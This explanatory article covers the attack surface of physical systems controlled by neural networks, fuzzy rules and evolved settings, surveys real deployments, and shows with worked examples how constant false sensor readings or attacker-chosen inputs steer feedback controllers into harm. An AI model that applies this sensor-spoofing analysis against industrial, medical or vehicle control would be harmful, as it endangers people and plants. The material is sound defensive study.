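# The attack surface of physical systems controlled by neural networks, fuzzy rules and evolved parameters

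## What is soft computing, and how does it come to control machines?

Soft computing is a group of methods that give approximate answers from imprecise data, mainly neural networks, fuzzy logic and evolutionary algorithms. Engineers use them to control machines, among other things. In a cyber-physical system, computers read sensors and drive motors, valves or heaters that change the physical world. *Soft Computing Techniques for Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Atif, Latif and colleagues, 2018) lists power grids, water networks, factories, vehicles and health care among the places where such systems operate. The hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to information technology (IT), which handles e-mail, records and payments.

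Ordinary "hard" computing needs exact data and returns exact answers. Soft computing gives up some exactness to get an acceptable answer with less effort. Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley engineer who championed the name, illustrated this trade-off with the example of parking a car in *Fuzzy logic, neural networks, and soft computing* (1994). People park easily because nobody specifies the car's final position exactly. If it had to be accurate to within a few millimetres and a fraction of a degree, he wrote, parking would take hours or days of manoeuvring and measuring.

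### The feedback loop

Almost every machine discussed here works by feedback, as the heating in a room does. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the target temperature and turns the difference into a command. A valve on the radiator (the actuator) carries out the command, the room (the process) warms or cools, the thermometer registers the change, and the cycle repeats. The controller's only information about the room comes from the thermometer, so if the thermometer reads three degrees low, a good controller will heat the room to three degrees above the target and hold it there.

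The standard industrial controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Åström and Hägglund (2019) make an educated guess that billions of control loops are installed each year. They describe the PID controller's output as a combination of three terms. The first reacts to the present error. In a heating system, the colder the room, the wider the valve opens. The second accounts for past errors, so a room that has stayed half a degree too cold all morning gradually gets more heat. The third anticipates future errors by extending the current trend, so the valve starts to close before the room reaches its target temperature. Tuning the controller means choosing how strongly each term counts. Once those three numbers are fixed, the controller's response to any error is easy to work out on paper.

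The loop's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it, including the thermometer, the wiring, the controller's settings and the valve. A safety interlock is a separate mechanism that stops or limits the process when it crosses a fixed bound. For example, a thermal fuse cuts off an electric heater whatever the controller commands.

### How each method produces a decision

A neural controller uses a trained neural network to turn readings into commands. In the heated room, the network might receive the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour. Each unit in its first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and the last layer's result is the valve position. A training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network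 either reproduces the recorded decisions of a good controller or scores highly on a measure of comfort and low fuel use, called the reward. The finished network may have thousands of weights, few of which mean anything on their own, so an engineer usually has to try an odd combination of readings to find out how the network responds to it.

A fuzzy controller works from rules written as sentences, such as "if the room is cold and getting colder, open the valve wide". Fuzzy logic lets a temperature belong to "cold" to a degree, whereas ordinary logic would need a sharp line between cold and not cold. One reading can therefore count as largely cold and slightly comfortable. The controller works out how far each rule applies and blends the rules' outputs accordingly. Lee's survey *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) divides the controller into four parts: an interface that turns measurements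 into degrees of membership, a knowledge base that holds the rules and the meanings of their words, the logic that applies the rules, and a second interface that turns the blended result into a single command.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good settings by keeping and varying the best-scoring candidates over many generations, usually before the heating controller goes into use. Suppose the candidates are a hundred different sets of strengths for the three PID terms. The algorithm scores each set on a simulated winter day, keeps the best, mixes pairs of them, changes a few numbers at random and scores the new sets. After enough rounds, an engineer copies the winning set into the real controller. The algorithm selects only by score, so a set that scores well for a bad reason survives as easily as one that scores well for a good reason.

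These methods can drive an actuator directly, tune another controller or advise an operator. The evolutionary search tunes a controller, and fuzzy rules can too. Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, describe how Mamdani, Procyk and Baaklini added a layer of "metarules" to a steam-engine controller to change its basic rules according to how well the engine was running. MYCIN, an early advisory program, questioned a clinician about a patient with a suspected infection and then suggested a diagnosis and a therapy. Its reasoning was not formally fuzzy, though Gaines and Shaw find that it came close. Under one of its rules, there was "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.7, for a particular kind of bacterium. The clinician could ask "why?" and see the rule.

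The role matters a good deal for security. A wrong direct decision reaches the valve within one cycle, while a wrong tuning can stay in the controller for months. Bad advice takes effect only if a person acts on it.

### From fuzzy sets to ANFIS

Engineers wanted to use soft computing to control processes too complicated to model exactly. The classical method, as Gaines and Shaw described it, was to fit the process with instruments, gather data under many conditions, build a mathematical model, and derive the best possible control from the model. This worked very well on systems that engineers had designed to be easy to model. It often failed on a kiln or a smelter, because the optimal controller required a more precise model than anyone could build.

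Human operators ran those same kilns anyway, with rules of thumb. A training manual for lime kilns instructed them to increase the fuel and the fan speed when the burning zone was slightly too cool, and to reduce the fuel and the kiln speed when it was drastically too cool. (The fuel instruction reverses between the two cases, which no controller that simply adds fuel in proportion to the error would reproduce.)

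Zadeh provided a way to write such rules mathematically. He had been a leading figure in classical system theory for fifteen years before he published "Fuzzy sets" in 1965, which introduced partial membership in a set. Some colleagues were appalled, including Rudolf Kalman, a major figure in control theory, who said the proposals could be "severely, ferociously, even brutally criticized from a technical point of view".

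The first convincing fuzzy controller came about partly by accident. At Queen Mary College in London, Ebrahim Mamdani and his student Sedrak Assilian wanted to study learning, so they set a program to learn from scratch how to run a real steam engine built in the laboratory. According to Gaines and Shaw, the program had not learned to do this by the time the engine ran out of water. Mamdani and Assilian then primed it with an operator's verbal rules, translated by Zadeh's method. One rule cut the heat sharply when the pressure was far too high and not already falling at a fair rate. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) describes how the computer interpreted these rules while the engine ran.

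*An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1999; first published in 1975) reports that the rules alone were "far better than expected". According to Gaines and Shaw, they compared favourably with a PID controller tuned for best performance, and the learning program found only worse strategies when it tried to improve on them. The experiment used one small engine, but over the next decade engineers in many countries repeated the result on other processes, including pig-iron smelting, which people had thought impossible to control effectively by automatic means. Lee's list of milestones includes a heat exchanger and a cement kiln in 1977 and wastewater treatment in 1980. Lee also admitted that nobody yet had a systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller.

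Two later developments made fuzzy control rely less on the operator's own words and more on data. In 1985, Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno replaced the vague conclusion of each rule with a small formula that engineers could fit to recorded measurements. In 1993, Jyh-Shing Jang published ANFIS, the adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system, which arranges fuzzy rules as the layers of a network so that training can adjust them. The practical motive, according to Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026) in *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, is that a pure fuzzy system grows exponentially with the number of its inputs, and learning helps to handle larger problems. Learning also made fuzzy systems depend on training data, unlike the steam engine's handwritten rules.

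By the early 1990s engineers were freely combining these methods, and Zadeh grouped fuzzy logic, neural networks and probabilistic reasoning under the name soft computing. He included genetic algorithms, the best-known evolutionary algorithms, under probabilistic reasoning. He listed the aims of soft computing as tractability, low cost, a high "machine IQ" and robustness.

### Two meanings of robustness

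A machine is robust in Zadeh's sense if it tolerates noise and imprecision, behaving acceptably under typical disturbances to its readings. It is adversarially robust if it behaves correctly under the worst input an attacker can choose within stated limits. An engineer can support a claim of robustness in Zadeh's sense by sampling ordinary conditions, but a claim of adversarial robustness requires searching for the worst case or proving that no input within the limits causes harm.

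Atif and colleagues distinguish random faults from strategic threats by an adversary who wants to disrupt the system as much as possible. The field's methods mostly address random faults. Lee's survey, for instance, describes how to handle noisy measurements by replacing a batch of readings with a triangular fuzzy number, whose peak is the average and whose width reflects the spread. This works for a noisy thermometer, but it doesn't help when readings cluster tightly around a false value, because the average is then false and the small spread makes it look trustworthy.

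Some current work on neural controllers uses the same kind of test. In *Provable imitation learning for control of instability in partially-observed Vlasov--Poisson equations* (2026), a neural controller learns to suppress an instability in a simulated plasma while noise disturbs its observations. It kept the plasma stable for roughly twice as long as a baseline method across the noise levels tested. This is useful evidence about noise, but it leaves open what would happen if someone chose the observations to strengthen the instability.

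A system can be much more robust to random errors than to deliberate ones. Suppose an alarm adds up 10,000 sensor readings and trips when the total rises by 100 units. Random errors of about 0.01 units in each reading largely cancel, so the total moves by about one unit. An attacker who raises every reading by 0.01 units moves the total by 100 units and trips the alarm. Random errors would have to be 100 times larger to have a comparable effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of readings.

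Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that linear classifiers, which weigh and add their inputs much as the toy alarm does, are generally more robust to random noise than to an adversary, by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers, provided the boundary between decisions does not curve too sharply, and their estimates closely matched the behaviour of deep image-recognition networks. In their analysis of the linear case, an attacker confined to a randomly chosen hundredth of the possible directions of change needs a push only about ten times as large as the worst-case one. Real attackers control particular sensors, not random directions, so the figure is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that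 partial control can be enough.

Random testing is a poor way to find this weakness. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) concludes that searching for adversarial weaknesses with random perturbations may require computation that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Adding random noise during training did not fix the problem either. With very many inputs, it made the classifiers only slightly more robust, and the loss of accuracy seemed to outweigh that gain.

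All of this concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and applying it to controllers needs care. Many controllers have only a handful of inputs. The square root of four is two, so by this argument an attacker who falsifies four readings does little more harm than random noise would. By the same argument, a vehicle that steers by a camera with perhaps a million pixels is much more vulnerable. A controller with few inputs can still be at risk, however. In the lime-kiln rules, the fuel command reverses somewhere between "slightly" and "drastically" too cool, and near that border a small false reading could do more harm than a large one elsewhere. A control loop also runs for many cycles, and a false reading can push the temperature the same way every time, whereas noise pushes it up one moment and down the next.

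Some direct evidence comes from control, and it is milder than the classifier results might suggest. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) compares a learned controller with a switched controller in simulated flight, over 1,000 trials per configuration. When the aircraft's aerodynamics varied at random, the learned controller strayed from its path by 2.29 metres on average and the switched controller by 4.98 metres. When an adversary chose the variations, these errors rose by about a fifth, to 2.77 and 5.96 metres. The results show that a learned controller need not be the weaker one, but they do not settle how either controller would cope with false data, because the adversary altered the aerodynamics and not the sensor readings.

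### The vocabulary of attacks

Security researchers classify attacks on learned systems by when the attacker intervenes, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has published a common terminology.

An evasion attack changes the inputs of a finished model so that it makes a wrong decision. In the heated room, for example, an attacker could falsify the thermometer reading. A poisoning attack changes the data, reward or score that shapes a model during training or tuning, such as the records of past winters that a heating controller learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model to appear only when a chosen trigger is present.

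Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attackers fall somewhere in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that are open in normal use. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst-case adversary.

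## Which industrial, medical and transport systems rely on it?

No public register lists the machines controlled by neural networks, fuzzy rules or evolved settings, so nobody can say how many there are. Manufacturers usually sell controllers as finished products and publish little about the methods inside them. Evolved settings are even harder to count, because the three gains entered into a PID controller look the same whether a person or an evolutionary search chose them.

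The evidence covers individual systems and comes from makers' brochures, regulators' approvals and the trade press. Makers have something to sell, so their savings figures deserve more doubt than their descriptions of how a system works. "Routine use" below means day-to-day work on a real process or patient, not a fixed-term trial or a simulation study.

### Fuzzy rules in cement kilns

A cement kiln is a long, slowly turning furnace that bakes ground limestone and clay into hard lumps called clinker. Rotary kilns were hard to model precisely, so engineers turned to supervisory systems based on how kilns were observed to behave, according to *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*. The same paper dates the first fuzzy experiments at a cement plant to 1978, a year later than the date for the cement kiln on Lee's list of milestones. F.L. Smidth, a Danish builder of cement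 plants, sold the method from about 1980.

A supervisory system adjusts the targets, or set points, of the ordinary controllers. If the burning zone is a little too cool, the fuzzy rules might raise the target for fuel flow from 10 to 10.2 tonnes an hour. A PID controller then opens the valve until the flow meter reads 10.2. Without the supervisory system, an operator would make the same change by hand.

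F.L. Smidth's current successor product is ECS/ProcessExpert. In Global Cement's *FLSmidth releases update to ECS/ProcessExpert 8.3 process control system*, a product manager said that it combined fuzzy rules with model predictive control to compute new set points continuously. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the effect of each possible series of moves. It makes the first move of the best series, then repeats the calculation with fresh readings.

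The cement business now trades as Fuller Technologies. Its 2025 brochure, *ECS/ProcessExpert Solution*, describes the same combination of methods for kilns, coolers and grinding mills. The customers it names include a CEMEX plant in Croatia, which uses the software on a cement mill, and a GCC plant in Chihuahua, Mexico, which uses it on a kiln. This is good evidence of routine use, but the performance figures need care. At Chihuahua, consumption of alternative fuel rose from 0.50 to 0.70 tonnes an hour, which the company reports as an improvement of 28.6%. The correct figure is 40%, and dividing the increase by the new rate instead of the old one gives 28.6%. The error understates the benefit, but it suggests that nobody checked the table closely.

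Fuller Technologies may be phasing out the fuzzy rules. Its *Solutions for Advanced Process Control*, a July 2026 brochure for the same product, does not mention fuzzy logic. It promotes a "self-adaptive controller", which adjusts to changes in the plant without a fixed model, and optional AI soft sensors. A soft sensor estimates a quantity that no instrument can measure in time. Laboratory results on clinker quality arrive late, so the soft sensor predicts the quality from other readings and feeds its prediction straight into the controller. The new brochure may reflect a new design or only new marketing. Either way, kilns with older versions presumably still run on fuzzy rules.

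Several things limit what this software can do. Operators set the order in which the kiln should use its fuels, and the software increases each fuel only as far as the emission limits allow. It also validates measurements before using them, though Fuller does not explain how. In an advisory mode, it recommends actions and leaves the operator to carry them out.

The cement industry has moved away from learned control once before. In 2001 the German company Powitec introduced a controller that used machine learning and a camera pointed at the main flame. It ran a rotary kiln for more than 24 hours without manual intervention, according to World Cement's *High level control in cement production*. Other suppliers followed with model-based controllers. But by 2020 many companies had returned to fuzzy logic, which the magazine called more robust, and kept the predictive models for soft sensors.

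ABB's *Advanced process control & analytics optimize cement kiln operation* also lists fuzzy logic among the methods in its Expert Optimizer, alongside model predictive control. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) gives a figure of 195 rotary kilns for that product. This is the closest figure to a count of kilns that use fuzzy rules, but it is a poor substitute because it does not separate them from kilns that rely on the package's other methods.

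### Reinforcement learning in chemical and gas plants

Fuzzy kiln control began with rules that people could state. A reinforcement learning program needs no such rules because it learns by trying actions, receiving a reward for each result and gradually favouring the actions that lead to higher rewards.

The best-documented industrial example is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two of the column's valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not fully achieved. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said his team looked for a job that still needed frequent human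 action and left alone the loops that PID controllers already ran well.

The algorithm that took over the valves is Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which the Japanese automation company Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa describes it as reinforcement learning and does not call it a neural network. In machine learning, a "kernel" measures how similar two situations are, and kernel methods decide what to do in a new situation by comparing it with examples. As with a neural controller, training still determines how FKDPP turns readings into valve positions, which is important for security.

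ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa introduced the algorithm in stages. They first built a simulator from the plant's data and trained the algorithm there, so that its early mistakes could not affect the plant. Engineers then examined its behaviour and trained it further if they could not explain what it did or saw no clear energy benefit. For the next six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and typed into the plant's main control system when they agreed. The algorithm began controlling the valves directly only after this period.

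The first full test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that nobody had to take over manually and that the column made no substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of further operation. By the time Sakura spoke at Yokogawa's 2026 conference, the system had been in routine use for more than four years. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference, so the account is not an independent audit, but it comes from the customer and includes details that a competitor or a regulator could check.

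Yokogawa calls this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. That search would miss any use that was never made public. The companies also report a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, but that figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the cut for the whole column may be smaller.

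Yokogawa says the controller is robust because it coped with outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C, and because the same model kept working after engineers modified the plant during maintenance. Four years of operation through changing weather, feedstock changes and repairs is good evidence of robustness in Zadeh's sense, but not of adversarial robustness.

The limits on the algorithm are clearer than in most cases. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits confine its commands, the existing alarms and safety interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off and return to conventional control.

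A larger installation followed at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Aramco and Yokogawa commissioned several FKDPP controllers. The controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas by washing it with amine. Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* describes them as coordinated and in direct control of the process. As at ENEOS, training began on a simulator. The companies then introduced direct control in three phases.

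Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports early results of 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use. The companies kept the plant's existing safety and interlock functions. At both plants, the algorithm learned from a simulator, and any mistake in the simulator can carry over into what the controller learns. Engineer Live says the controllers work out their strategies "without predefined models", but a simulator is a model, though the algorithm may not require an engineer to write equations for the process.

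Yokogawa launched a commercial version of the method in February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers near the machines they run (Yokogawa, 2023). The customer supplies a real machine or a simulator, and the learning happens through a cloud service sold by annual subscription. Yokogawa warns buyers that the learning "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model" and that the result depends partly on the quality of their data.

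*Refining India 2025* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, describes a similar service for whole plants. The customer provides two years of process history, software builds a simulator from it, reinforcement learning produces a control model, and an on-site computer runs the model. Yokogawa's November 2026 press release on CENTUM R7.02 (2026) announces a new version of CENTUM, the company's main control system for large plants. The new version, on sale from 19 November, supports "AI control" and includes "AI estimation" as standard. Plants will therefore be able to get these functions with the control system, without a special project like the one at Yokkaichi, though it is unknown how many will switch them on.

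### Cooling systems, neural hardware and evolved settings

Cooling suits learned control for much the same reasons as distillation. It uses a lot of energy, and its pumps, fans and chillers affect one another in ways that are hard to model. Google first gave its data-centre operators recommendations from neural networks, then announced in 2018 that the networks were controlling cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose from the settings that met its safety constraints. The local control system then checked each instruction against its own limits, and operators could take over at any time.

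Ordinary buildings have used soft computing for much longer. One industrial air conditioner from Mitsubishi had 25 fuzzy rules for heating and 25 for cooling, and reportedly used 24% less power than the previous design. Companies such as BrainBox AI in Montreal now sell software that predicts a building's temperatures and adjusts its heating and cooling equipment accordingly. No public count of such buildings exists, and "AI" in a product description could mean that a neural network, a fuzzy rule or an ordinary schedule makes the decision.

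Some industrial controllers can also run neural networks on their own hardware. Siemens, for example, announced a module in 2018 that runs trained networks alongside its S7-1500 controllers. A typical use is recognising an object in a camera image so that a robot can pick it up. The network then supplies a reading, such as the object's position, and a conventional program controls the robot's movement. Sales of the hardware would therefore be a poor measure of how often networks control machines directly.

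Evolutionary algorithms have the widest gap between papers and known deployments. Many studies use them to tune PID controllers, mostly in simulation. Many others apply them to economic dispatch, which means deciding how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost. Large grid operators such as PJM in the eastern United States rely on mathematical programming instead. One likely reason is that mathematical programming can put an upper limit on how much more a schedule costs than the cheapest possible one, which an evolutionary search cannot do. Engineers probably do use evolved settings in working controllers, since the tools are easy to get, but few have a reason to publish this.

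### Insulin pumps and other medical devices

Medical devices are better documented because regulators must approve them. An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose levels, a pump that delivers insulin, and an algorithm that sets the dose every few minutes. Commercial systems for type 1 diabetes are hybrids, meaning the user still has to enter meals.

*The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* sorts the algorithms into PID control, model predictive control and fuzzy logic, and calls fuzzy logic the less common approach. A fuzzy system follows rules that reflect how experienced clinicians reason. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* describes a version whose rules use the glucose level, how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. One rule might give extra insulin when glucose is high and rising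 faster and faster, and another might hold insulin back when glucose is high but already falling.

The same overview describes MD-Logic, a fuzzy algorithm that adjusts the steady background flow of insulin and adds single correction doses automatically. Weak evidence suggests that Medtronic's MiniMed 780G pump uses it, as is sometimes claimed. The 780G gives automatic correction doses, and *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the trial comparing it with its predecessor, the 670G, was named Fuzzy Logic Automated Insulin Regulation (FLAIR). In that trial, adolescents and young adults spent more time in the target glucose range with the 780G and about the same time with low glucose.

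*The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, however, lists the 780G as a PID controller with insulin feedback and automatic corrections, and *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* also describes it as PID. Fuzzy rules could still govern the corrections while PID control sets the background flow, but a trial's name doesn't prove what runs in the product. Until Medtronic or a regulator specifies the algorithm, it is safest to call the 780G a PID system that may have a fuzzy component.

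FDA's *MiniMed 780G System* records US approval on 21 April 2023, but the algorithm has changed since then. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for one later version describes changes to how the system calculates corrections and adapts to its user from day to day. FDA approved a further change to the 780G on 11 December 2025. Research on one version may therefore not apply exactly to the pump a patient wears today.

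The 780G has insulin limits that adapt to the user. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* adds that the system caps automatic corrections and predicts whether a correction would push glucose too low. Because these checks use the same sensor as the dosing decision, they are not independent of it the way a thermal fuse is independent of a thermostat.

Most competing systems, including Tandem's Control-IQ, CamDiab's CamAPS FX and Insulet's Omnipod 5, use model predictive control. Diabeloop's DBLG1 is closer to soft computing. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* describes its algorithm as inspired by model predictive control, with machine learning inside a model of human physiology and an expert system on top. The iLet from Beta Bionics combines three algorithms, one each for background insulin, corrections and meals.

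Soft computing is less established in the operating theatre. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested fuzzy controllers that adjust anaesthetic drugs according to measurements such as blood pressure or muscle response, but these remain research systems. Automation is more advanced in ventilators. Dräger's SmartCare/PS, a commercial product, gradually reduces breathing support according to rules drawn from clinical knowledge, but such rules need not be fuzzy, and there is no good reason to count it as a fuzzy system. FuzzyKBWean, a research system from Vienna, used fuzzy rules for the same task, but it advised staff instead of changing the ventilator's settings itself.

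### Trains, cars, traffic lights and aircraft

Fuzzy control's best-known public success was on the subway in Sendai, Japan. Seiji Yasunobu and Soji Miyamoto of Hitachi published simulations of a fuzzy controller for the subway in 1985, and the system went into service when the Namboku Line opened in 1987. It handled acceleration, braking and stopping. For each available power or brake setting, it predicted what the train would do and used fuzzy rules to weigh comfort, energy use and stopping accuracy at the platform. A separate train-protection system enforced the speed limits. The 1987 deployment is well established, but today's trains on the line may use a different controller.

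In the 1990s, Mitsubishi, Volkswagen and other carmakers also sold cars with automatic gearboxes that used fuzzy logic. The rules inferred the driving situation from signals such as speed and throttle position. On a long descent, they might keep the car in a lower gear so that the engine helped slow it. A wrong gear is usually less dangerous than a wrong steering command, and the gearbox can block a shift that would damage the engine. Manufacturers rarely publish their shift software, so nobody outside the industry can say how many cars on the road still use fuzzy rules.

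Driverless taxis depend far more heavily on neural networks. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other US cities. Baidu runs a comparable service in China. Networks identify road users, predict their movements and help to plan the car's path. The operators restrict the cars to areas they have prepared, and remote staff can advise a car that gets stuck. Since 2024, Tesla's driver-assistance software has used networks for nearly every step from camera images to steering, but the version sold to private owners requires the driver to supervise it. Both kinds of system are in routine use.

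Learned control is far less common in traffic lights. Many researchers have trained signal controllers by reinforcement learning, but usually in simulated cities. Google's Green Light project works with real junctions, but it only recommends timing changes, which city engineers can accept or reject. The ENEOS system was also advisory for its first six months.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that looks up the best manoeuvre in very large numerical tables. Researchers trained neural networks to approximate those tables in far less memory, and the networks have become a standard test case for methods that prove properties of neural networks. They are a research version of the system, so experiments on them do not show that aircraft rely on neural networks to avoid collisions.

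The table below brings these systems together. "Unknown" in the last column means that no reliable public evidence settles the point.

| System | Component | What it decides | What bounds it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS/ProcessExpert in cement plants | Fuzzy rules with model predictive control; newer versions add self-adaptive control and optional soft sensors | Set points for kilns, coolers and mills | Emission limits, measurement checks, operators | Routine use; share still using fuzzy rules unknown |
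| ABB Expert Optimizer | Fuzzy logic with model predictive control | Operation of kilns, mills and blending | Technical, environmental and contractual constraints | Routine use; number of fuzzy kilns unknown |
| FKDPP at ENEOS Materials | Reinforcement learning with kernels | Two valves on one distillation column | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks, operator stop | Routine use for over four years |
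| FKDPP at Fadhili | Several reinforcement-learning controllers | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Existing safety and interlock functions | Commissioned; savings preliminary |
| CENTUM R7.02 | "AI control" and "AI estimation" | Depends on the plant | Depends on the plant | On sale from November 2026; uptake unknown |
| Google data-centre cooling | Neural networks | Settings of cooling equipment | Safety constraints, checks by the local controller, operators | Direct control announced in 2018; present extent unknown |
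| Evolved controller settings and power dispatch | Evolutionary algorithms | PID strengths, output of power stations | Depends on the controller that receives them | Mostly research; deployments unknown |
| MiniMed 780G | PID control, possibly with a fuzzy component | Background insulin and correction doses | Adaptive limits, capped corrections, low-glucose prediction | Routine use; US approval in 2023 |
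| DBLG1 | Machine learning with an expert system, inspired by model predictive control | Insulin doses | Model of human physiology, expert system | Commercial product |
| Fuzzy anaesthesia control | Fuzzy rules | Flow of anaesthetic drugs | Clinicians' supervision | Research |
| Sendai subway | Fuzzy rules with prediction | Acceleration, braking and stopping | Separate train-protection system | Routine use from 1987; present controller unknown |
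| Automatic gearboxes | Fuzzy rules | Choice of gear | Checks against damaging shifts | Sold in the 1990s; present number unknown |
| Waymo robotaxis | Neural networks with other software | Perception, prediction and the car's path | Restricted areas, remote assistance | Routine use |
| Tesla driver assistance | Neural networks | Steering, speed and braking | Driver's supervision | Routine use |
| Google Green Light | Learned traffic models | Recommended signal timings | Approval by city engineers | Advisory use in some cities |
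| Neural version of ACAS Xu | Neural networks that approximate tables | Avoidance manoeuvres | None in service | Research |

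## How do its failures differ from those of ordinary IT?

In a typical IT compromise, an intruder steals a password or exploits a bug, then copies files, encrypts them or transfers money. The administrators disconnect the affected machines, fix the bug and restore the files from a backup. Recovery can take weeks and be very expensive, but the loss is mostly data, money and working time.

Much of that routine fails when an attack misleads a controller. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) summarises the difference as IT managing data and OT controlling the physical world. (NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the guide in January, so details may change.) Some differences apply to any machine with a feedback loop, including one run by a plain PID controller. Others arise only when training or tuning has set the controller's behaviour.

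### Intact code, wrong decision

*Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a reply by Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues to a US government request of September 2024, describes two general ways to subvert a controller. An attacker can take over the controller or feed it false input so that it computes harmful commands. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed more than a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, did the first by reprogramming industrial controllers. In principle, an engineer could have found the change by comparing the running program with the original.

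False input doesn't alter the program, so there is no such change to find. The program does its arithmetic correctly, but the resulting command is wrong for the real state of the process. Redundant controllers work well against random faults, because two healthy ones can outvote a broken one, but they help little against false input. If three copies of the same network receive the same false reading, they all compute the same wrong command, so voting doesn't reveal the error.

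A patch can't easily fix a neural controller's bad decisions. A bug in an IT program usually sits in a few lines of code, which the vendor corrects once for every customer. In a neural controller, the fault lies in the combined effect of thousands of weights, and engineers can rarely identify the ones responsible. They can retrain the network, but the new one may respond badly in other situations. Any replacement also takes a long time to reach the plant. NIST notes that the vendor and the user must both test OT updates thoroughly, that the owner must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that the system may need revalidation. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT.

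This applies most strongly to neural networks. Once someone notices the problem, an engineer can retype three evolved PID settings in a minute or rewrite a bad fuzzy rule. If the attacker reached the sensor data through an ordinary software bug, a patch can still block that access.

### How feedback carries an error

A small example shows what a false reading does inside a loop. Suppose a tank holds a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and x(t) is the number of degrees above the target temperature at step t. The reaction speeds up as it warms, so without control any deviation grows by 10% per step. The controller adds or removes heat, u(t), in proportion to the thermometer reading, and the thermometer has a constant error of d degrees:

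x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), where u(t) = −0.6(x(t) + d)

Putting the second formula into the first gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.6d. With an accurate thermometer, d is zero and the loop halves any deviation at each step. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, a tank that starts at the target drops to 0.6 degrees below it, then 0.9, then 1.05, and settles at 1.2 degrees below. In general, it settles where x(t+1) equals x(t), which is at x = −1.2d.

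This error always pushes the same way, so the loop never averages it out. If the thermometer's errors were random, with a standard deviation of one degree and independent from step to step, the tank's temperature would vary by about 0.7 degrees around the target, but its average would be right. A brief error also fades. If the thermometer reads one degree high for a single step, the tank's temperature shifts by 0.6 degrees and is back within 0.1 degrees of the target three steps later. Mertoguno and colleagues regard this kind of physical inertia as a defence. A large tanker takes minutes to change direction, so a disturbance lasting milliseconds hardly affects its course.

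This calculation does not depend on learning, since the −0.6 could be the proportional term of a PID controller. Adding the integral term would bring the thermometer reading exactly to the target, but the tank would then stay one degree too cold.

Tiwari's *Attacking a Feedback Controller* (2015) studied the same problem in a model of a conventional cruise controller that keeps a car behind the one in front. The controller is a single linear formula. Under this formula, when both cars travel at the same steady speed, a speedometer reading 1 metre per second too low shortens the gap by 4 metres. Tiwari had a program search for sequences of false speed readings, within a fixed error limit, that an attacker could use to cause a crash. The program found none with errors of up to 2.1 metres per second, but with errors of up to 2.2 it found a sequence that caused a crash within six seconds. If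 the controller first received two seconds of true readings, a crash in under six seconds required errors of more than 2.6, so the controller was most vulnerable just after the driver switched it on.

Conventional control can therefore fail abruptly too. But an engineer can use this controller's one-line formula to work out roughly where the danger begins, while a neural controller has no such short formula. The program checked the model only every two seconds, so it could have missed some crashes.

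### The local Lipschitz constant

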